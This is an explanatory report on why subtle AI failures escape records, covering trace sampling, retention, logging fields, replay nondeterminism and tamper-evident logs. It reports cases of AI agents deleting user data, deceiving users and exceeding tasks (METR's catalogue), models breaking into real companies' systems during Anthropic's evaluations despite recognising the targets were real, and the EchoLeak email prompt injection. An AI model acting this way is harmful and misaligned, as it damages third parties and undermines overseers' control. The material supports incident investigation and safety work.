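Suppose a service handles one million requests a day, and a fault makes 100 of the answers wrong. The operator keeps every trace with an error or a long delay, plus 1% of normal traces, and deletes them all after 30 days. On average it keeps the trace of one wrong answer a day, and on 37% of days (0.99¹⁰⁰) it keeps none. If the same fault had made those requests return errors, the operator would have kept all 100 traces.

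Suppose somebody notices the fault on its 42nd day. By then the service has given about 4,200 wrong answers. The operator still holds traces from days 13 to 42, with about 30 wrong answers among 300,000 normal traces. The traces from the first 12 days, including the onset, are gone, so an engineer can't compare the last good requests with the first bad ones to see what changed.

Surviving traces may not contain the answers either. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still marked as under development in April 2026, sets out what software should record when it calls a model or runs a tool for one.

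| Requirement | What the trace contains |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; for a model call, also the provider |
| Required when available or applicable | Requested model, conversation identifier, type of error |
| Recommended | Model that answered, temperature, top-p, token counts, reason the answer ended, name of any tool |
| Only if the operator opts in | System instructions, user messages, model outputs, tool arguments and results |

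OpenTelemetry advises against capturing the text by default because it is often large and sensitive, storing it costs money, and regulations may apply. Operators can turn recording on. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and adding a reference to the trace.

With the default settings, the one wrong answer kept each day would be recorded only as numbers, such as its token count, so an engineer couldn't tell that it was wrong. The missing text matters even more for agents. If an agent deletes a user's home directory, as GPT-5.6 did in the cases OpenAI investigated, a default trace would name the tool that ran the command but omit the command itself.

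### Notice

Health metrics and benchmarks miss many subtle failures (see the previous section), so people find a large share of them by reading what the system produces. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, and nearly all of them kept passing. A person found about 70% of the failures by noticing something odd in the output, such as a digest that seemed shallow or a message that never arrived. The failures had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu then spent half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, and these sessions kept finding more than the automatic checks did.

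A language model can also hide a fault by producing plausible text despite it. In one of Wu's cases, a malformed character broke a request, and a logging mistake put the resulting error messages where the program expected research notes. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered in a routine digest. Nothing in the text showed that anything had gone wrong, so a reader could have noticed only by knowing that there was no such crisis.

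In the 60-day failure, which involved backups to an external disk, the operating system was blocking both the backup program and some of the diagnostic tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which were recorded as normal. Some of the evidence that software captured throughout those weeks was false.

Other failures can't be seen in a single answer. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes one in a gateway, a program that passes requests to several AI providers. Two processes handling the same conversation each read its history, added a new turn and wrote the history back, so the later write erased the turn that the earlier one had added. The model then answered without part of the conversation, and to a user its answers would have seemed a little less coherent than usual. Every request returned a success code, and speed and error rates stayed normal. Pandey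 and Singh found the problem only because they were running a benchmark that measures how consistent a model stays over many turns.

Standard quality scores can fail in the same way. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) summarises a study of seven kinds of failure in agent systems. No standard metric in the study detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 through five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

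### Declaration

Someone who notices a problem still has to decide that it warrants opening an incident. Companies set thresholds for that decision, usually based on failed requests or affected customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a Microsoft monitor that opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. The wrong answers in the example above would not count as failed calls. Even if they did, their rate of 0.01% would be only 1/400 of the threshold.

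A lower threshold would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms. At Microsoft, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services, so engineers already had reason to want less sensitive monitors. Low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve, because engineers often left them open for long periods.

When a small deviation causes no obvious harm, staff also come to regard it as normal and judge the next one against the new standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Suppose a team accepts any new version of a model that scores no more than 0.3% below the one before. If every version loses exactly that much, the score will have fallen by about 6% after 20 versions (1 − 0.997²⁰), although no version has failed the test. Nobody has hidden anything, but there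 was never an obvious incident to record. Comparing the latest version with the one from 20 releases ago would reveal the decline, if the team had kept the older version.

People also overlook routine warnings. A component in Wu's system failed to find a configuration file and switched to a mode without its usual filter. It logged this, but nobody read the entry, and the component ran without the filter for five days.

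### Retention

The retention period begins when software writes a record, and most of it can pass before anyone starts to investigate a subtle failure. An operator that declares an incident can suspend deletion but can't recover records that have already expired. Anthropic's routing bug of 2025 began on August 5. Under a 30-day retention period, traces from that day would have expired on September 4, the day the company deployed its first fix and almost two weeks before it published its report. If Wu had kept logs for 30 days, they would have covered only half of the 60-day backup failure when the cause emerged.

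Some contracts have zero-retention terms, under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after responding. This protects trade secrets and medical details from leaks and from the provider's own staff, but if the customer complains a month later, the provider has no answer to examine. The customer may have saved the text but can't know which server produced it or how that server was configured. To find out, an investigator would have to match the text with the provider's technical records, which is possible only if both the customer and the provider have kept the request's identifier.

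Storing text apart from traces, as OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive data, creates a similar risk. If the two stores delete data on different schedules, an engineer may follow a reference in a trace to text that has already been deleted.

### Publication

A report on an outage tells customers about something they have already experienced, and it may reassure them. A report on a subtle failure may be the first they hear of it. Someone who relied on a faulty answer then learns that there is a reason to complain, and the report supplies the dates and the error rate. This legal exposure gives a company a strong motive to say nothing, particularly when the harm is spread thinly among people who would otherwise never find out. (Some laws require certain reports regardless, as a later section explains.)

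Concern for reputation can also keep failures off the public record, because companies that disclose more appear to fail more. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 public records of AI agent failures and security problems up to September 5, 2026. It warns that the counts depend on who publishes, and that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. It therefore does not use the counts to estimate any vendor's risk, but a journalist or a competitor may do so. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of Indian telecommunications, also lists organisational hesitancy and a lack of incentives among the barriers to reporting.

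Security is a better reason to withhold details than to publish nothing. When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations, it withheld most of the transcripts to protect those organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) still describes the methods, the consequences and Anthropic's own mistakes. A company that finds an exploitable flaw may need to fix it before publishing anything. But an attacker would gain very little from learning that a router had sent some questions to the wrong servers last month, so security is hardly a reason to keep most losses of quality secret.

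It is hard to tell from company filings how much firms hold back. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but it matched them by type of risk. A match therefore means only that a company mentioned that kind of risk, and the company may not have described the incident. Where a filing mentioned no such risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had failed to disclose the cost. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

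### What studies of declared incidents leave out

Nobody can count failures that were never recorded, so the evidence that they are common is indirect. One approach is to check how many of a large operator's declared incidents were subtle. Chen and colleagues did this with Microsoft's internal incident database for June 2020 to February 2024. They used hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services for general statistics, and a much smaller set of high-severity incidents to classify symptoms and causes. Two researchers labelled the smaller set independently and agreed almost perfectly. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) later examined every high-severity incident over three months in a Microsoft service that runs AI models.

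| | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to February 2024 | April to June 2025 |
| Incidents with classified symptoms or causes | High severity only, number withheld | 156, rated 2 or 2.5 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 4 |
| Incidents that automatic monitoring did not detect | 38.3% of all generative AI incidents | 26% |
| Incidents involving invalid output | 14.5% | About 3% |

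In the earlier study, people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents but only 13.7% of those in other cloud services, which suggests that monitors were missing much of what went wrong. Part of the gap is probably due to the products being new, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. They also had less varied monitoring, with 26 different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 elsewhere. Newer products might catch up, but Chen and colleagues also note that users often had to report invalid output, which a monitor that counts errors would miss even in a mature product.

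Invalid output in that study included declines in response quality, which accounted for 10.7% of the high-severity incidents, and faulty content filters, which accounted for 3.8%. So some subtle failures do become serious, formally declared incidents. However, the detailed set included only incidents with a high severity rating and a detailed root-cause analysis, which favoured well-understood cases. Most incidents in the database had lower severity ratings.

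The 2025 sample is even more one-sided. All 156 incidents are classified under error codes, 115 of them (74%) under code 500, a general server error. Even the few incidents with invalid output have an error code. In one case the paper describes, malformed speech output caused errors in the software reading it. The sample therefore contains no incident classified as a successful request with a bad answer.

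Such failures may have been rare in that service, or engineers may have rated them below 2.5 or never declared them. Neither study can show which explanation is right, because both began with incidents that somebody had already declared. Ranganathan and colleagues also left out lower-severity incidents to avoid diluting the analysis with "low signal events", and they acknowledge that these incidents may be under-represented. Outsiders can't check the samples, because Chen and colleagues withheld the actual numbers under company policy and Ranganathan and colleagues cited confidentiality agreements.

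Wu looked specifically for silent failures in a single personal assistant and found 22 in eight weeks, each with a full postmortem. Wu ran the system, studied it and classified its failures with an AI model's help and no independent check, so the count is weak evidence about other systems. It also excludes failures that were still unnoticed when the study ended.

### The records that do exist

Public bug trackers offer some of the best evidence that subtle failures do get recorded. *Ekka* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing silent errors, searched the trackers of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. It searched for bug reports containing words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", and found 90 silent errors after removing irrelevant reports. Developers had closed 70 of these reports, so many came with a record of the fix.

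Users of open-source projects, unlike users of a commercial service, can run the software on their own machines, examine the code, and file a report without anyone's approval. Nobody has to keep private conversations, because the person reporting the bug can supply an example. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company called Metriqual, had less success collecting gateway failures. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether one of the silent ones came from a public tracker or from their own tests. They left the category for faults in the model's own behaviour empty because they had no case with good enough evidence. They argue that silent failures persist because they never enter the process of alerts, investigation and postmortems.

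The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures of every kind, and it relies on volunteers and news reports. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them on October 13, 2025. An average of more than four reports per incident suggests that the database consists largely of events that attracted attention. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news coverage favours novel, emotive or measurably harmful incidents and leaves out many technical ones, and that reports can take months to reach a database.

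The bias may be growing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses the database to build an index for insurers, suggests that individual failures will get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says under-reporting probably already outweighs the extra reports that public interest in AI brings in, but it does not measure this. Slow harms are also harder to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three public repositories, including this one, warns that effects such as growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.

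Records of agents exceeding their instructions are more detailed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

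| Source of METR's cases | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations of models | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

System cards are documents that AI companies publish about their new models. The 21 cases from Anthropic's cards, 13 of them about the model Mythos Preview, show that a company will sometimes publish faults that outsiders could not have found. The record depends heavily on that choice. The catalogue has seven times as many cases for Anthropic's agents as for OpenAI's, mainly because Anthropic published more in enough detail for METR to use, so the counts are not a measure of how often each company's agents misbehave.

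In its evaluations, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, but even its own contribution includes only the 18 incidents it considered most interesting after a quick review. That selection is reasonable for a readable catalogue, but it can't show how common the behaviour is.

METR reports that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught them all. An agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue, so this finding is weaker evidence than it seems. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

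### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

Stored transcripts revealed the failures that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, which nobody had noticed when they happened. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar behaviour. It found suspicious runs the same day and stopped all such evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

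The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, took credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to reach further systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

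These were six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had kept a random 1% of its transcripts, it would have had a 94% chance (0.99⁶) of losing all six. Under a 30-day retention period, the April transcripts would have expired at least seven weeks before the review began. The other parties' records did not help, because the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

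The transcripts also contained the models' written reasoning. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop. Mythos 5 considered whether publishing the package might be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An engineer with only a list of network connections could have worked out what the models did, but not that they responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

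The evidence in this case was captured and kept but went unread for up to three and a half months. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have found the problem sooner by monitoring the runs as they happened or by reviewing the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. The claim that subtle failures are seldom kept on record therefore needs to be narrower, because an operator may hold complete evidence of a failure without any record that a failure occurred. This account comes only from Anthropic, which said it was discussing an independent review with METR. The transcripts were unusually easy to keep because they came from the company's tests, not from customers' conversations.

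### The case against keeping more

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping more records. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their employers and their families, and every stored copy can leak or be misused. Most stored conversations have nothing to do with any fault, so almost everyone whose privacy is at risk gets no benefit from an investigation. The privacy controls that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025 also protected users every day when nothing was wrong.

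The cost of keeping records depends on the product. If a chat request and its answer take 20 kilobytes, one million a day add up to about 7 terabytes a year, which fits on a single large disk. If an agent's transcript takes 2 megabytes, one million a day add up to 730 terabytes a year. An operator also has to pay for security, backups and a way to search the records.

Too many trivial entries can make a record less useful. If an operator declared an incident for every odd answer, people would soon stop reading the list. Google's engineers similarly advise against unimportant tickets.

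Keeping suspicious cases for longer addresses much of this. Tail sampling can select traces by any label attached to them, so an operator can have a small program grade each answer and keep the traces it flags. In the earlier example, suppose the program flags half of the 100 daily wrong answers and, by mistake, 0.1% of the good ones. The operator then keeps about 1,050 traces a day, including 50 wrong answers instead of one. A full year of flagged traces comes to about 383,000, not many more than the 300,000 normal traces that the original policy holds at any time. The program flags only the kinds of fault it was built to detect, so the operator still needs a small random sample to find the others.

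Operators can keep statistics after deleting the text they describe. Grafana Labs advises operators to calculate metrics before sampling, so that the metrics cover all requests. If the operator in the example stores only the daily number of flagged answers, it will see a rise from about 1,000 to about 1,050 when the fault begins. That is hard to distinguish from chance on any one day, but over the 12 days whose traces have expired, the excess of 600 is more than five times the usual random variation. An engineer could then estimate when the fault began, even if no private conversations were kept. Counts broken down by server and software version would also help to narrow down the cause, though the engineer couldn't recover the content of the wrong answers from them.

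Companies could record trivial failures by spending less effort on them than on serious ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log agent incidents systematically but reserve deep investigations for the most serious, with independent researchers leading or reviewing them. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so no company could do one for every entry. An entry written in a minute would still let someone count similar cases later.

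Confidential reporting of near misses, as in aviation, is meant to reduce the fear of legal and reputational harm. Staff or companies report to a trusted body, which shares the lesson without naming them. The two cases that companies gave METR anonymously are a small example of this in AI. Anonymity is harder to preserve in an industry with only a few leading developers, because the model version, the tools and the date may be enough to identify the company. But another operator would need those details to check whether it has the same fault.

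## What must be logged to reconstruct a failure

In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, but public accounts do not establish why the model complied. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that the model may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or may have identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out which, an investigator would need the text that reached the model, the model's reasoning, and a record of Microsoft's changes to Copilot's defences.

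### Causes and the records that reveal them

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are development choices that stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the harness. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are the agent's own visible mistakes, which system and contextual factors make possible. The term "cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that it has a human-like mind.

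Cognitive errors can occur at four steps. Suppose an agent is adding subscription payments to a website. It may overlook code that already does part of the job (observation), or fail to realise that subscribers must pay again every month (understanding). It may build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or choose the right design but forget to handle failed payments (action execution).

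Investigators need three kinds of information to identify these causes. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and other software around the model. System documentation and access cover the system's design, its change history and, in serious cases, the model itself. Tool information covers each tool's version, what it allowed the agent to do, and its state before, during and after the agent used it. Ezell and colleagues match these records to the causes roughly as follows.

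| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, harness logs, documentation, change logs | Yes | | |
| User prompts, outside information, tool details | | Yes | |
| Model's reasoning, responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timestamps, identifiers, versions and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is too narrow, because user prompts and outside information are relevant to cognitive errors too. An investigator can't say that an agent overlooked a warning without knowing whether the warning was in its input.

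### A log entry for one action

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to delete old test data but keep the archive folder. An hour later, the agent deletes the archive. A log entry for that action, with invented values, might look like this:

| Field | Example | Question that needs this field |
|---|---|---|
| Time and position | 14:03:22.418 UTC, October 5, 2026; step 17 of run 8c41 | Did the agent act before or after the user told it to stop? |
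| Model version | Weights build 0921-b | Did the failures begin with new weights? |
| Prompt version | System prompt 212 | Was the agent under instructions to confirm deletions? |
| Harness version | 4.8.1 | Did the failures begin with a harness release? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.99, seed 55102 | Could the command have come from an unlikely random draw? |
| Server | Machine 118, TPU, serving software 3.2 | Do the failures cluster on one type of machine? |
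| Input | The exact text sent to the model at this step | Did the model still have the instruction to keep the archive? |
| Output | The model's reasoning and proposed command | Did the model choose this folder, or did the harness alter the path? |
| Tool call | Delete-folder tool 2.3, path /data/archive | Which command ran? |
| Tool result | Success, 4,112 files removed | What did the user lose? |
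| Permissions | Write access to /data, granted by the user at 12:58 | Was the agent allowed to delete this folder? |
| Active experiments | New conversation summariser, group B | Did the failure affect only people in the trial? |

In this example, the input field contains a summary of the first hour of the conversation, and the summary leaves out the instruction to keep the archive. The experiments field shows that the user was in a trial of a new summariser. An engineer can then check whether other users in group B lost instructions in the same way. If the log held only the user's original message and the deletion, the engineer would probably conclude that the model had ignored an instruction. The team might reword the system prompt, and the summariser would keep dropping instructions.

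The log entry needs both the command the model proposed and the command that ran, because the harness can alter a command before running it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a format with a separate field for each. The format also records the verdict of any automatic safety check, any human approval, the sources the agent read, and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task.

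OpenTelemetry's default traces omit the details of a tool call. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds a similar gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity. The draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient.

Permissions are easy to record badly. In a case Zhao invented for teaching, a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's log for one email records a click on "confirm" in its chat window. But the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the policy. The agent's own software wrote the log entry, which shows only that a click occurred under a certain account.

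Researchers disagree about recording the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it, although they acknowledge that it does not always match how a model reached its answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. The reasoning is worth keeping where the operator has it, because in Anthropic's 2026 evaluations nothing else showed whether the models had recognised real targets. An investigator should still check it against the commands that ran.

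A business that uses a model through an API can fill in the log entry only for the parts of the system it controls, such as the prompt, harness and tools.

### Why a replay may not fail again

An engineer can use the log entry for step 17 to send the same input to the model again. If the model proposes a harmless command this time, the log may still be correct and the fault may still be there.

The simplest reason a rerun can give a different answer is random sampling, so the engineer needs the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes only the sampling, and the probabilities can still vary slightly from one run to the next.

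The same input can produce different outputs because the order of addition affects rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The server's software picks the fastest order for each batch size, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The difference usually matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, as with borderline inputs.

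In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed how much a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. The company asked a 235-billion-parameter model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which removes random sampling, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

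Suppose a failure occurred only after the rarer wording. Each replay would have a 0.8% chance of producing that wording, so an engineer would need about 370 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.992³⁷³ ≈ 0.95). On an idle test server that handles one request at a time, the batch size would never change, and the rarer wording might never appear.

Engineers can remove this variation by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. But the method is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

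Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that one request can slow down all the others in its batch. A batch of 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower code, and output fell by 56% to about 415 tokens a second. Their method instead generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in fixed-size blocks and discards everything after the first mismatch. Only requests that need repeatable answers are checked, and more than half of those pass without losing any tokens.

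Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74% with the fixed order of addition. CoRun reads each prompt separately and then fills every batch to the same size with dummy entries, which made it 15% to 324% faster than the fixed-order method. The gain depends on a busy server, because with only one active request most of the work goes into the dummy entries. The researchers give a proof that answers repeat, but their test was small, with 32 prompts on each of three models and at most eight tokens per answer. The guarantee no longer holds if the hardware, the number format, the low-level software or the way the model is split across chips changes.

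These methods help an investigator only if the operator was already using one when the failure occurred. Switching one on afterwards makes the answer repeatable, but that answer may differ from the one the user received. Switching it on may even hide the fault. Anthropic's compiler bug of 2025 appeared only at certain batch sizes, so replaying a request at one fixed size might never have reproduced it.

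Tools make an agent's run even harder to repeat. A web page may have changed since the original run. The archive folder no longer exists, and if it were restored, repeating the command on the live system would delete it again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a way to replay runs of systems with several agents. During the original run, the software records every model and tool response, the order of events and the configuration. It then supplies the recorded responses during the replay, so an engineer can follow the original run step by step and see what the harness did with each response. Because the replay reuses the model's responses, it can't show how often the model would make the same choice again.

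The model may also have been retired. Its weights take little space to keep, since a model with 235 billion parameters at two bytes each is 470 gigabytes. To run it again, the operator also needs the old serving software and the same type of chip, either of which it may have replaced. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access so that investigators can use the same model version and runtime environment as in the incident.

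### Protecting the log from changes

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone altered the log. The simplest protection is to give the agent permission to add log entries but not to edit or delete them. Append-only storage applies the same limit to everyone. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage with a hash chain enough for a company's internal audits.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry affects every later hash. As a toy example, suppose each entry records how many files an agent deleted, and its hash is the last two digits of (7 × the previous hash) + the number of files.

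| Entry | Files deleted | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 × 0 + 2 | 02 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 × 2 + 5 | 19 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 × 19 + 3 = 136 | 36 |

If somebody changes the 5 to a 1 and leaves the hashes alone, a check exposes the edit because the second hash is still 19 when it should be 15. But somebody who controls the whole log can recalculate the later hashes as 15 and 08, and the false log passes the check. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the final hash with a copy of the original, 36, that somebody else holds. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has a practical way to construct a different entry with the same hash, but somebody who controls the whole log can still recalculate the hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed permission system for agents, therefore lets operators store the latest hash outside the system.

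If the agent deleted four more files and the harness never logged it, every hash would still be correct and the final hash would still match the outside copy. The chain can show that nobody changed the three entries after the copy was made, but it can't show that there were only three deletions or that the entries were true when the harness wrote them. An independent record could reveal the missing deletion. If the storage system's own log lists 14 deleted files and the agent's log lists 10, an investigator knows to look for the other four.

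In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved record lacked tool calls the model had made. SWE-agent had rejected those replies, for example because they contained several calls at once, and had saved neither the replies nor its rejections. Nothing in the records showed that anything was missing. The researchers also made another harness omit or invent model output in 28 runs while keeping a hash chain, and the chain passed its check in every run.

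Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered records. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, an AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The researchers then kept a second log outside the harness, at the points where it called the model and acted on the computer, and compared the two logs. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The researchers designed the alterations themselves, so real tampering might be easier or harder to catch. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

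Zhao distinguishes proving a claim about an agent from disproving it. One reliable record of an unapproved email and a complete list of approvals are enough to disprove the claim that a person approved every email. To support the claim, an auditor needs independent evidence that would have revealed any other email, such as the log of a mail gateway that the agent can't bypass. Even then, the two logs may not match. In Zhao's example, the gateway log shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. The auditor still can't say who sent the fourth, because a person could have used the same account.

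Protecting a log adds little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to each recorded event. It groups hashes into a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until only one remains, so an auditor can check a single event without downloading the others. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Publishing the final hashes on a public blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, which is worth paying mainly when the parties to a dispute have no outside record keeper they both trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not guarantee that every event reaches the log.

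### How much to store

An agent's log can become very large because the harness normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose an operator handles 100,000 runs a day, each run has 50 steps, and each step adds 8 kilobytes of text. Storing the full input at every step takes 8 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) kilobytes, or 10.2 megabytes per run, which is about 1 terabyte a day.

The operator can save most of this space by storing each piece of text once and listing, in the entry for each step, the hashes of the pieces that the harness sent. Each run then takes about 541 kilobytes, with 400 for the text, about 41 for the lists, and 100 for the other fields if they need 2 kilobytes per step. That comes to about 54 gigabytes a day. The lists are worth keeping because they show what the model received. When Claude Code began dropping the model's earlier reasoning in March 2026, a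 log of only the new text at each step would not have shown that anything was missing.

The operator must then decide how long to keep the entries. Suppose a fault affects 10 runs a day and somebody notices it on the 45th day, after 450 faulty runs.

| Design | Storage | Faulty runs still on record |
|---|---|---|
| Every run for 30 days | 1.6 TB | 300, none from the first 15 days |
| A random 1% of runs for two years | 0.4 TB | 4 or 5, spread over the whole period |
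| Every run for 7 days, and 0.5% flagged by a trigger for two years | 0.6 TB | 70 if the trigger misses the fault, or about 220 if it catches 40% |

Keeping all logs for a short time suits failures that people notice quickly, such as a deleted folder. A sample of logs kept for longer can show roughly when a common fault began, but will probably miss a single serious accident. Saving logs when a trigger occurs, such as a complaint or an unusual command, preserves the most relevant runs if the trigger works. This design needs the seven-day store, because software that starts recording full detail only after the trigger misses the steps that led to the failure.

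Keeping a 2-kilobyte summary of every run for two years would take another 0.15 terabytes. Each summary would record the run's versions, server type, experiments and outcome, so that groups of runs could still be compared after the conversations were deleted. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping full logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or financial decisions, even if nothing has failed.

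Keeping logs longer increases the risk to privacy, which tools can limit in several ways. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents, removes secrets and personal data before it writes anything. This is the safest time to remove them, but the removed text might be what caused the failure. *aiAuthZ* erases the content of old entries and keeps their hashes, so an auditor can still verify the chain and the outcome of each decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

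### The ISO standard

Operators do not yet have a finished international standard for these logs. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 will describe common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the draft standard had just reached the final-draft stage. ISO's project record, which Zhao cites, put it at stage 50.20, the final ballot before publication, from August 28, 2026.

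A European standard, prEN 18229-1, is also in preparation and is meant to support the logging duty in the EU's AI Act. According to VDE, a German standards and engineering association, it refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and covers how to choose which events to log, how to monitor a system after its release and what to tell the organisations that use it. Its status on September 29, 2026, was "Under Approval".

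## Finding the root cause

An engineer can see from a complete log what a system did, but still has to work out which condition to change to prevent the failure from happening again. A root cause is a condition without which the failure would not have happened, and whose removal prevents a repeat. Both parts of this definition are counterfactual, meaning they concern what would have happened if something had been different. When they can, investigators determine whether a condition is a root cause by removing it and running the system again.

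### Root causes, triggers and safeguards

Most failures involve several conditions with different roles. The table uses details from Anthropic's report to sort the conditions behind the Claude Code bug of March 2026, in which the harness kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

| Role | Meaning | In the Claude Code case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that sets off the failure at a particular moment | A user returned to a session after more than an hour |
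| Root cause | A necessary condition whose removal prevents a repeat | Code that cleared old reasoning on every later turn instead of once |
| Contributing condition | Something that makes a failure likelier, worse or harder to find | An unrelated display change that hid the bug in most command-line sessions |
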